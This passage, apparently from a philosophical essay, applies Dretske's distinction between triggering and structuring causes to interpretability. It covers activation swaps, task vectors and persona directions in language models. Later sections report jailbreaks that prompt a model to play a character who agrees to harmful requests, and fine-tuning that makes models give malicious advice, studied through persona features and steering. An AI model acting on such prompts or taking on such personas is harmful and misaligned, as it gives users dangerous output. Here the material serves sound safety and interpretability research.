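**h**′ = (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).

The second coordinate is now above 0, so the verb becomes plural. The model appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the gender neuron does nothing.

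The same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that does such sums almost perfectly. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found a two-dimensional part of the activations where swaps worked well. One direction there separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along it alone didn't change the answer. Moving along another direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by ten.

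The researchers then removed this part of the activations. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1% on average. Swapping this part had let them control the tens digit, but the model could add almost as well without it.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep their broad definition of implementation and to require that an explanation also predict behavior on new cases. For example, if a child has learned to compare two pairs of shapes by the obvious algorithm, we can expect her to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows too, provided she can tell "up" from "down". An explanation that fits only the examples used to find it doesn't support such predictions, so by this standard the non-linear function that failed on new names explains very little.

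Huang and colleagues tested whether causal variables help to predict when a language model will be right. They first found the variables behind its correct answers to familiar questions. They then gave it new questions that differed from these in ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars. For each new question, they took the value of the key variable and inserted it into runs on questions the model had already answered correctly. If these runs tended to give the same answer as the model gave to the new question, they predicted that this answer was right. Across five tasks, the method improved the average score for predicting correctness on unfamiliar inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods.

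This is good evidence that some of the variables researchers find are more than products of the search, and Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings to find them. But some false matches can also predict new cases. The carry mapping worked on sums that the search hadn't used, because both of its directions kept their roles in those sums.

### A cause or a summary?

A higher-level variable can summarize many states of a network and also be a cause. The sum in the first example is a cause on Woodward's revised definition if setting it changes the output. If the output is also the same whichever realizer of a given sum the experimenter installs, describing the cause as the sum leaves out nothing that matters to the output. A successful abstraction can provide evidence that both conditions hold. Like any experiment on a higher-level state, it won't persuade someone who thinks only the realizer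 produces the output.

The false matches raise a different problem, which the distinction between realizers and separate causes helps explain. In the example with the added neuron, the swap was a fat-handed intervention because it changed both the neuron and the direction that controls the verb, like switching on a bulb that both lights and warms the seeds. Woodward's exception for realizers doesn't apply, because the direction doesn't realize the subject's gender. An experimenter can change either one without changing the other, and changing only the neuron doesn't affect the verb.

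Researchers can therefore check a successful swap by changing each of its components separately. If the output changes only because the swap also altered something that doesn't normally change with the variable, they have found a way to control the network but haven't shown that the variable affects what the network normally does. They can also remove the proposed activations and measure the drop in accuracy. Because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't normally rely on those activations.

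## Structuring causes: explaining why a causal pattern exists

Swapping activations can show that an internal state leads a network to a certain output, but not why the network is arranged that way. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that beliefs and desires explain something similar in animals and people, namely why a brain state leads to one movement rather than another. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is the event that starts a process at a particular time, and a structuring cause is whatever shaped the system so that this event produces one effect rather than another.

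### The thermostat and the garage door

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine visiting a friend whose automatic garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and sends current to the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. A visitor who knew all this could still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner had found that opening the door cooled the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. Whatever led to the wiring is the structuring cause, and it explains why warmth opens the door rather than starting the furnace.

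Dretske also uses the term for the arrangement itself. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he says that moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and that the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. These are present features of the computer, so they can still be changed, just as an electrician can rewire the thermostat today. Nobody can now change the owner's reason for the thermostat's wiring, because the joke is in the past.

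Let C be the state of the metal strip, S the wiring, and M whatever the thermostat switches on. Then

M = f(C, S),

where S fixes how M depends on C.

| | Cool day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|
| Wired to the garage door | Nothing happens | The door opens |
| Wired to the furnace | Nothing happens | The furnace starts |

Changing a thermostat's wiring changes the outcome only on a warm day. Someone who rewired it on cool days would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that the wiring had no causal role. The same experiment on a warm day would show that the wiring is a cause by the interventionist test. So a structuring cause does not initiate the outcome, but people can often intervene on it and see the effect when the trigger, here warm weather, is present. The same may be true of vectors inside a language model that set its task or character.

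The formula does not determine which variable is the trigger. If an electrician connects the garage door on a day that is already warm, the door opens at once, and this time the wiring triggers the opening. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, makes the related point that whatever caused the thermostat to have its present wiring was also a trigger, since it triggered the change in the wiring. Something is a structuring cause only in relation to a particular effect and a particular background condition.

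The history of the wiring, H, affects the door only by way of the wiring. In the notation for screening off,

P(M | C, S, H) = P(M | C, S).

Anyone who knows the temperature and the wiring can predict what the thermostat will do, and learning that the owner was joking doesn't improve the prediction. But the joke does explain why the thermostat is wired this way. Several objections to Dretske depend on the difference between explaining why S is as it is and explaining what happens once S is in place.

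### Behaviour as a process

If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves but she hasn't moved it. Dretske therefore reserves the word "behaviour" for a process in which some internal state C causes a bodily movement M. When Bonnie moves her arm herself, a neuroscientist can explain why it moved by tracing the nerve signals that made the muscles contract. Explaining why she moved it means explaining why C caused M, and Dretske thinks that her reasons do this. If he is right, her reasons and her nerve signals explain different things, and Kim's exclusion argument, which is about two causes of one effect, doesn't apply.

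Ludwig replies that neuroscience can answer both questions. It can explain why C causes M by describing how certain neural connections became strong, and this explanation competes with Bonnie's reasons just as the nerve signals seemed to. Lee and Ross (2026) argue in *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* that a precise target guides causal explanation in biology and neuroscience. Dretske makes the target more precise, but that doesn't mean only psychology can explain it.

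Ludwig prefers to say that reasons depend systematically on neurophysiology. For example, his computer doesn't sink through his desk because the desk is solid, and also because electrostatic forces at their surfaces keep them apart. These explanations don't compete, because the desk's microstructure explains why it is solid. This seems a better model for reasons. But if it works, it works for movements as well as for processes, so Dretske's distinction is no longer needed to answer Kim.

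### How learning recruits an internal state

The distinction might still show how the content of a belief (what the belief is about) could matter to behaviour. The thermostat can't show this, because its wiring depends on the beliefs and aims of the person who installed it. Dretske needed a case in which a system acquires its wiring because of what its own states indicate, without a designer.

One state of affairs indicates another, on his strict definition, if it guarantees the other under fixed background conditions:

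P(F | C) = 1.

For instance, an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. Dretske's main example is a rat in a cage with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever releases food only when the light is on.

1. When the light comes on, it produces a state C in the rat's brain. C indicates that the light is on, but it doesn't yet make the rat do anything.
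2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and it gets food.
3. After this has happened a number of times, C begins to cause the pressing movement, M.
4. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on. Dretske concludes that C represents the light, and he counts it as a simple belief.

If the food had not depended on the light, C would not have gained control of the rat's paw. So the fact that C indicates the light helps explain why C causes M. Dretske treats a desire for food similarly, as a tendency to build links like the one between C and M when a movement brings food.

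The appeal to functions is meant to allow for mistakes. If C guarantees that the light is on, C can't occur when the light is off, so indication alone can never be wrong. But something can have a function and fail to perform it, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at "full".

Lockery and Stich compared this story with what neuroscientists had learned about the sea slug *Aplysia*. When something touches the animal's siphon, a fleshy spout, sensory neurons activate the motor neurons they connect to directly, and the gill withdraws. In one kind of experiment, researchers repeatedly shocked the animal's tail when one siphon neuron was active but not when another was. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to the neuron paired with the shock, and physiological studies traced the change to that neuron's connection with the motor neurons.

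This was classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the animal does, whereas the rat has to press the lever. The sea slug's connection also existed before training, which only strengthened it. Neither difference matters much to Dretske, because in both animals training changes S, and which link it strengthens depends on which internal state accompanies the relevant event. But he also has to claim that the link grows stronger because of what the state indicates, and his critics deny that the evidence supports this.

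### What does the state represent?

A single state usually indicates many things at once. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, and birds that have eaten a few monarchs learn to avoid them. These birds also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but don't taste foul. Suppose the sight of either butterfly produces the same state in a bird's brain. The state might represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or any butterfly that looks like a monarch.

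Dretske answers that a state represents whatever explains why it gained control of the movement. Lockery and Stich take this to mean that the bird's state represents the foul-tasting monarchs, since only they punished the bird. They then apply the same reasoning to a rat that gets food only some of the times it presses a lever while a light is on. By that reasoning, the rat's internal state should represent only the flashes that led to food, but the rat can't tell those flashes from the others and presses the lever for all of them. If we say instead that the state represents everything that produces it, we get the right answer about the rat, but the state can never be mistaken.

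So at least in these simple cases, learning doesn't fix content as precisely as ordinary talk about beliefs requires. A person can believe that the butterfly in front of her is a monarch, not just that it is either a monarch or a viceroy. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske has found a useful way to explain animal behaviour but a poor model of human belief.

### Content that arrives too late

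Ludwig's most serious objection concerns timing. C acquires the function of indicating the light only once it causes the rat to press the lever. Before that, C indicates the light but doesn't represent it. So C's representing the light can't explain how C came to cause the pressing.

He also puts the problem as an argument about explanation. Let B be the fact that C causes some movement, and D the fact that C indicated the light. On Dretske's analysis, to say that C represents the light is to say that B is true because D is. If we now explain B by saying that C represents the light, we get

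B because (B because D).

Ludwig calls this nonsense. What explains B is D, not the further fact that D explains B.

The explanation no longer looks circular once we add dates. Suppose the rat learned to press the lever on Monday and presses it again on Tuesday. C gained control on Monday because it indicated the light, and this helps explain why C has control on Tuesday. But the rat's connections on Tuesday screen off how they arose. If a surgeon had made the same connections on Monday instead, the rat would press the lever the same way on Tuesday, although on Dretske's view C would then represent nothing. The training explains the connections, which explain Tuesday's press, and C's representing the light seems to add nothing to either explanation.

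Dretske replied that representation is relevant because it points to the features that were the causes. Ludwig asks why, in that case, we don't just cite those features. One answer is that people usually know what someone believes but rarely how her brain came to be organized. This justifies mentioning beliefs, much as a barometer reading justifies a forecast, but it doesn't make their content a cause.

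Hofmann and Schulte (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *The structuring causes of behavior*. They first argue that Dretske must divide meanings much more finely than seems natural. They then argue that even these meanings are not the structuring causes of behaviour, because facts about what a state indicates, which help make up its meaning, are better candidates. Finally, they reject those facts too, in favour of facts about which states and conditions actually occurred together.

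The rat example helps show why someone might take the last step. Suppose C occurs whenever the rat sees anything bright, but the light was the only bright thing in the cage. Over the rat's whole life, C doesn't guarantee that the light is on, so without further conditions it doesn't indicate the light. The training would still have linked C to the lever, because C, the light and the reward occurred together in the cage. Dretske could reply that his definition allows for background conditions, and that C did indicate the light inside the cage. But the rat's brain changed because of what happened during the training trials, and whether C would also have occurred with the light on other occasions made no difference.

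Even if these arguments are right, something about the rat's past training still explains why the light now makes it press the lever. But the arguments challenge the claim Dretske most wanted to defend, that the meaning of the rat's internal state explains this.

### Reasons without a history

Ludwig asks us to imagine a man who has existed for only five minutes. If he opens a window, we would say he did it because he wanted fresh air and thought opening the window would help. On Dretske's account this can't be the explanation, because the man has no past in which learning could have given his internal states their content.

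A follower of Dretske could deny that the man has any beliefs or desires yet. Ludwig anticipates this, and says that the ease with which we explain the man's act by his reasons is evidence that beliefs don't need a history of learning. He adds that the man could be 30 years old, provided that he didn't learn his dispositions. The evidence is only an intuition, but one that is hard to give up, especially for someone who imagines being that man.

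The example counts against the view that the man's reasons are facts about his past, because he lacks a past of the right kind. It counts less against the idea of a structuring cause. The present arrangement of his brain, S, helps to explain why wanting fresh air leads him to the window and not to the fridge, and an experimenter could alter S and see whether he did something else.

### Many actions from one belief

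A woman who believes that a colleague has insulted her may do nothing, return the insult, or start planning his downfall. Her response depends on her temper and her other beliefs and desires, all of which can change from week to week. Ludwig calls this the plasticity of behaviour. In the simple version of Dretske's account, a state gets its content by coming to cause a particular kind of movement, so its content could explain only that kind of movement.

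The formula can allow for this if we add the person's other beliefs and desires, D:

M = f(C, D, S).

S then fixes what the belief leads to in combination with each set of other states. It is hard to explain how learning could produce an S like this. Rewarding a rat strengthens its tendency to repeat a movement. It is much less clear how rewards could prepare a belief to work with desires the person has never had, and lead to actions she has never tried. Ludwig doubts that there is a coherent account of this. *Content, intention, and explanation* raises the related problem that even if Dretske can explain individual pieces of behaviour, he can't explain how they fit together into coherent sequences.

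These are objections to reward as the source of S. People's brains allow the same belief to lead to different actions, and we can ask why a given combination of states leads to one action and not another, whatever the answer is.

Many critics also complained that Dretske had answered the wrong question. He explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but they wanted to know how the content of Bonnie's belief matters on the particular occasion when she turns the steering wheel. One reply is that something can matter on a particular occasion without being the trigger. For example, the door wouldn't have opened this morning if the thermostat had been wired differently. But this reply works only for things that are present on the occasion, like the wiring, and on Dretske's account content consists partly of facts about the past.

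In 2003, the philosopher Carrie Figdor proposed repairing Dretske's account by extending his nonreductive view of behaviour to beliefs and desires. Figdor argued that this would let their content play a causal role in each individual movement. If this succeeds, it meets the critics' demand, but the content of a belief and the neural properties of the same state would again have to explain the same movement, which Dretske's distinction was supposed to avoid.

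### Intentions that do not start the action

Intentions may fit the distinction better than learned beliefs do. In *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, Pacherie proposes that intentions are structuring causes of action. On her view, physical triggers explain why a movement happens when it does, and intentions explain why movements of this kind rather than another happen in the circumstances.

She uses this to answer a challenge from the physiologist Benjamin Libet. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note when they became aware of the urge. On average, they reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Scalp recordings showed preparatory brain activity, called the readiness potential, about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that this unconscious activity, not the conscious intention, started the action.

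The readiness potential is too faint to see in a single recording, so Libet averaged many recordings, aligning them at the moment of movement. His method therefore missed similar activity that wasn't followed by movement. Schurger and colleagues suggested in 2012 that such activity rises and falls all the time. In their model, agreeing to the task brings a person's brain activity closer to the threshold for moving, and a random fluctuation then carries it across. They tested this by interrupting people during the wait with a signal to respond at once. As the model predicted, quick and slow responses were equally common throughout the wait.

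Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrist flexes when activity exceeds 10, and that random fluctuations add between 0 and 4 units to a resting level. If the resting level is 3, activity never goes above 7 and the wrist stays still. If agreeing to the task raises the resting level to 7, any fluctuation of more than 3 units will flex the wrist. The fluctuation explains why the wrist moved when it did, while the raised resting level explains why a fluctuation of that size led to movement.

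This is a good reason to reject the inference from "the intention did not start the movement" to "the intention did not cause it". But it doesn't show that a conscious intention raised the resting level, since an unconscious process might have done so. Schurger and colleagues take no position on exactly how the feeling of an urge relates to crossing the threshold.

Everyday triggers can work similarly. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition* considers a driver who stops automatically when a traffic light turns yellow, probably without much conscious reflection. If an earlier intention to drive safely made the driver ready to respond this way, the stop depended on that intention although the light triggered it.

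An intention can have this role within seconds of someone forming it, whereas Dretske's rat needs many rewards. Pacherie describes intentions as setting up nested structures that the person can rearrange while acting. She admits that Dretske's approach is still underdeveloped in explaining how structuring causes can be so flexible.

### History as a cause in neuroscience

Neuroscientists can now make an animal feed or freeze by switching on selected neurons with light. Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, argue that such an experiment identifies only a trigger for the behaviour. The same neurons would have a different effect in a brain with different connections, so a full explanation must also include the animal's actual connections and the history that produced them.

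Potter and Mitchell begin with single neurons. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals it receives, but also on its electrical state and the strength of its connections, which together set its criteria for firing. If we change the criteria, the same signals may no longer make it fire. The criteria therefore count as causes by the interventionist test, even though they don't push anything. Evolution and the animal's own experience are structuring causes of these criteria, and Potter and Mitchell hold that such past events are as much a part of what causes behaviour as neural activity at the time.

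The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes an experiment in which the same signal comes to produce different behaviour. An animal learns that a tone predicts a reward, and it approaches when it hears the tone. Researchers then follow the tone with a punishment instead, and the animal learns to avoid it. The input from the auditory cortex is the same before and after, so the change in behaviour must come from how the rest of the brain responds to that input.

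In the same discussion, the philosopher Aliya Rumana objects to calling a neuron's criteria causes. Researchers rarely intervene on the fine structure of a neuron, because they lack the tools to do it well. They usually change the animal's task and see how the neuron responds. She thinks structure explains what an animal can do and activity explains what it actually does, so calling both causes is misleading.

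These interventions are hard to carry out, but interventionism requires only that they be possible. If a stronger connection would have made a neuron fire in response to the same signals, the strength of the connection made a difference to the firing. But the thermostat table supports another of Rumana's claims, that researchers should locate triggering causes before they look for structuring ones, because researchers learn nothing from changing the wiring unless the trigger occurs.

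Her own example is how people stop a movement they have already begun. Brain scans linked stopping to a region at the front of the brain, the right inferior frontal gyrus. That link didn't explain how a signal to stop could overtake a signal to move that had started earlier. In 2004, Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that the signal to stop takes a shorter pathway through the brain. Activity in the region triggers stopping, and the length of the pathway explains why the signal arrives in time.

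Potter and Mitchell's claim about history needs a qualification. An animal's past affects its response to a tone by shaping its present brain. Two animals with exactly the same brain and surroundings would respond in the same way, even if one had learned the response and the other had been born with it. A scientist would therefore change the response by altering the brain as it is now, but would study the animal's past to learn why the brain is that way.

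Mitchell goes further and says that patterns of neural activity have their effects because of what they mean to the animal. But in the discussion with Rumana he also identifies a pattern's meaning with its effects in the system. If the tone means danger only in the sense that it makes the animal flee, that meaning explains the fleeing no better than fragility explains why a glass broke. To avoid this, he could base meaning on the animal's past encounters with the tone, as much of the paper does, but he would then have to answer Ludwig's objection that the animal's present brain state is enough to explain its behavior.

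## Standing states in a network that set how it responds

A language model has no wiring like the thermostat's, but three things could play a similar part in explaining its responses: the training that shaped its weights, the weights themselves, and the activations from earlier text in a conversation, which affect how the model handles later text.

In Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, only the training is a structuring cause in the historical sense, because only the training is in the past. The weights and earlier activations are present conditions that researchers can still change. These conditions screen off the training, just as the thermostat's wiring screened off the owner's joke.

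The weights are most like the wiring, because they stay the same whatever the input. But every answer depends on them, so citing them doesn't explain why a model answers "hot" with "cold" in one conversation and with "chaud", the French for "hot", in another. That difference must come from the earlier text and the activations it produced.

### Task vectors

A prompt can set a model a task by example. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", although nobody has changed its weights. In 2023, two research groups found that they could carry a task like this over to a new prompt without the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson copied the activations at the last token before the answer, which they called a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from a few attention heads, the components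 that bring information from earlier positions to later ones. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) sets out their procedure, which has roughly four steps:

1. They write prompts with correct examples, and others in which they shuffle the answers so that the examples show no consistent task.
2. For each head, they insert its average activation from the correct prompts into a run on a shuffled prompt, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
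3. They take the heads with the largest effects and add together those heads' average outputs on the task.
4. They add the resulting vector to the activations at the end of a new prompt that has no examples.

If this works with a vector for antonyms, the model answers "tall" with "short" and "early" with "late". The input word triggers the answer, and the vector sets which mapping the model applies to that word.

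How well it works depends on the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models with seven to nine billion weights each. With the best layer and strength for each task, the vectors gave accuracies of 82% to 98% for past tenses and 85% to 100% for plurals, but only 3% to 39% for spelling words backwards. They worked best on tasks that a model could already partly do without examples, so they seem to use existing abilities instead of adding new ones. The test prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of hot is", so the prompt helped set the mapping too.

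Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, avoided this problem by using prompts that combined two tasks, with examples of antonyms followed by translations into French. When the next word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector. Some of their vectors came from the heads with the largest effects on answers, as in the procedure above. Others, which they call concept vectors, came from heads that responded similarly to the same relation in every format.

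| Source of the antonym vector | Largest increases with the function vector | Increase for "sweet" with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", 56 points | 49 points |
| French examples | the starts of two French words for "sweet", 31 and 27 points | 54 points |
| Multiple-choice examples | an opening bracket, 53 points | 35 points |

The top row is good evidence that the vector set the mapping, since the word stayed the same and the answer changed. But the function vectors also carried over the language or layout of the examples they came from. Different realizers of the higher-level state "set to give antonyms" can therefore have different effects, which Woodward's condition on realizers rules out. The concept vectors come closer to meeting it, although Opiełka and colleagues found that they generally had weaker effects when the formats matched.

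A model can also be partly set for several tasks at once. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented the task with random mixtures of tasks. The outputs moved towards what each mixture predicted. In one experiment, the KL divergence between the outputs and the predictions (0 when two probability distributions are identical) fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they matched the directions to the wrong tasks, it stayed between 0.14 and 0.20.

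### How long a task vector lasts

Unlike a thermostat's wiring, which stays in place, a task vector seems to exist only briefly. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) copied activations from various tokens in a prompt with examples into a new prompt. In Google's Gemma 3 models, activations from the colon just before the answer let the model do the task on the new prompt, while those from other punctuation and labels almost always failed. Yet a probe could identify which of 14 tasks the original prompt contained from the activations at nearly any of these tokens.

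The vector's effect also often faded during longer answers. When the task was to do something different to each of several words, the copied activations usually helped only with the first word.

A better candidate for the standing state is therefore the activations at the examples' positions, which later positions can draw on each time the model has to answer. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this. The researchers blocked the final position's access to all but one example at a time, which gave them a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the vector the model forms from all the examples together. So the model seems to assemble a task vector from the examples' lasting activations when it has to answer.

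This is more like Pacherie's account of intentions than Dretske's account of learned beliefs. A few examples are enough to set up the state, no reward strengthens it, and it disappears when the conversation ends.

### Directions for a character

Researchers have also found directions that correspond to a model's character traits. In 2025, a group at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which they extract automatically from a written description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as steering vectors that can strengthen or suppress a trait and are computed in the usual way, from a difference of averages.

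Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to find a direction for the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play. They had three open models play 275 roles and subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the models' normal behaviour. Steering the models away from this direction made them more likely to adopt a role fully. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told to play a debugger and give its name, it normally identified itself as Qwen, but with steering it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

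Some prompts exploit this by telling the model to play a character who would agree to harmful requests. They got harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character. Lu and colleagues reduced the harmful replies by nearly 60% with a method they call activation capping, without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. If **v** is the assistant direction, with length 1, and τ is the lowest value they allow along it, the new activation is

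**h**′ = **h** − min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0) **v**.

For example, if the value along **v** is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2**v**. If the value is already above 5, nothing changes.

Without intervention, a model's position along this direction is not very stable and depends heavily on the immediate input. In long conversations, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. The position becomes a standing condition when researchers hold it in place by intervening at every token.

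### Persona features after narrow training

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's character by accident. After OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at once.

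From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the versions trained on bad advice give fewer of them.

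Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Together, the two studies intervene on all three of the candidates for a structuring cause:

- **Training.** Vetter and colleagues' models gave malicious or otherwise misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time after training on harmful advice, and at most 0.42% of the time after training on good advice from the same fields.
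- **Activations.** Steering with a single feature made a well-trained Gemma 3 27B misbehave in 62% of its replies, compared with 35% at most from bad training. Subtracting a feature from badly trained versions of Gemma 2 9B brought the rate down to about 1%.
- **Weights.** OpenAI's researchers took a GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its replies were still misaligned.

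In the last case, the bad training was still part of the model's past, but it had almost stopped affecting the answers because the weights had changed. We should expect this if the past affects the present only through conditions that still exist.

Steering can also produce misbehaviour through a different mechanism than training does. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, random features almost never caused coherent misbehaviour, so the persona features differ from random ones in this respect. But steering with the features that most strongly caused misbehaviour in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it in the badly trained versions of those models. As with the carry in addition, being able to control a behaviour through a state doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

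A feature can also become more active without any visible effect on behaviour. When OpenAI's researchers trained a model on a mix of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, but the model still passed their tests for misbehaviour. It began to fail at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may have been too weak to matter, or the test questions may not have revealed its effect.

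Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn about such characters in their original training, and that narrow training strengthens the features representing them because those features make the bad answers more likely. This resembles the training of Dretske's rat, except that the rat's internal state gained control because of what it indicated, while the persona feature would gain control because of the answers it promotes. The feature's history could therefore explain its role even if what it represents did not.

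The original training is also hard to investigate. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on cleaned-up versions of these pages did not reliably make them misbehave, but training on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same pages did, in up to 10% of replies. Because the developers haven't published their training data, outsiders don't know whether it included these pages. Researchers can therefore say much more about the present state of these features than about the events that produced them.

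### Varying the state and the input together

To show that a state sets how a model responds to an input, researchers should vary both independently. Take two settings of the state, s₀ and s₁, and two inputs, c₀ and c₁, and let Y be how strongly the model favours some output. The interaction is

I = Y(s₁, c₁) − Y(s₁, c₀) − Y(s₀, c₁) + Y(s₀, c₀).

The interaction is zero if changing the state has the same effect whatever the input. For the thermostat, let Y be 1 if the garage door opens and 0 if it doesn't. The door opens only when the thermostat is wired to it and the day is warm, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The formula is symmetric in the state and the input, so we still have to identify the trigger as whichever came last.

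The result can depend on how we measure the output. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, suppose that being set for antonyms adds 1 to the scores of "cold" and "sweet", and being set for French adds 1 to "chaud" and "salé" (French for "salty"). The word "hot" adds 1 to "cold" and "chaud", and "salty" adds 1 to "sweet" and "salé".

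| Setting and word | "cold" | "sweet" | "chaud" | "salé" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, "hot" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonyms, "salty" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| French, "hot" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| French, "salty" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer always has the highest score, so the setting determines which answer the model gives for each word. But the interaction for the score of "cold" is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The setting never changes how the model handles the word. The setting and the word each only raise the scores of a different group of answers.

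Real task vectors probably do more than this. Todd and colleagues found that information about the possible answers was not enough to reconstruct a working vector. When Nadaf translated vectors directly into scores for words, even vectors that produced over 90% accuracy gave the highest scores to an incoherent jumble of words. But later layers could still turn such a vector into a preference for a group of answers, so these findings don't replace measuring the interaction.

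Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, made this measurement for pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They point out that changing one component at a time generally can't reveal an interaction, because it doesn't test all four combinations of changed and unchanged components. When they tested the missing combinations, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the two heads' contributions were nearly additive. But they fixed the later head's output, which prevented the earlier head from changing what the later one computed, and a standing state might well work by making that kind of change.

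Studies of standing states have come close to the full test. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Chaeha Kim (2025) copied activations from late layers, which changed the type of task in every trial. For example, a model asked for someone's sport would name a food. A different swap changed a specific pairing, such as which sport went with Tim, in 62% of trials. Kim didn't combine the two swaps. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes successful swaps of the operation (antonym or synonym), the word and the language, which are the right factors to combine.

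To study personas, Lu and colleagues asked the model each of 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening exchanges in which it played some role. They found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between how far the model was from its assistant character and how often it gave harmful replies. They didn't report whether this relationship differed between questions. The opening exchange also stayed in the conversation, so its text could have affected the reply without acting through the persona direction. A cleaner experiment would set the direction by steering, keep the text the same, and include harmless questions too.

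### One answer or a pattern of answers

Most of these results are averages, and an average can hide effects in opposite directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering vectors moved between 29% and 43% of test cases in the opposite direction from the one intended. So even if a vector raises the average, it may not explain a particular answer.

Sometimes the rates are enough to say more. Suppose a state raises the rate of harmful replies from p₀ to p₁. Then at least

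(p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the harmful replies given in that state would not have been harmful without it. If the rate rises from 20% to 30%, this guarantees only a third. But the well-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B gave no misaligned replies in testing, and steering raised the rate to 62%, so the steering made the difference to nearly all of them. It doesn't explain why the other 38% of replies were not misaligned. That depends on the questions and on which tokens the software happened to pick.

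With a network, researchers can also test a single answer by rerunning the model without the vector, using the same prompt and the same random numbers for picking tokens. If the model now answers "salty" with the French word instead of "sweet", the vector made the difference on that occasion, though the answer "sweet" also depended on the word "salty". The comparison is less precise for a long reply, because one changed token alters the input for every token after it. The rerun can show that the reply would not have been malicious without the persona feature, but it can't show which later sentences the feature affected directly.

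## Information that can be read but does not drive behaviour

Some directions in a network's activations predict its output very well, but altering them does not change that output. Task vectors and persona features, by contrast, affect what a model does when researchers add or remove them.

### Why a probe can succeed anyway

Suppose researchers train a probe to tell whether a network will judge a film review favourable. Favourable reviews may contain more exclamation marks, so the probe could succeed by detecting exclamation marks even if the network ignores them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from grammar. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is instead.

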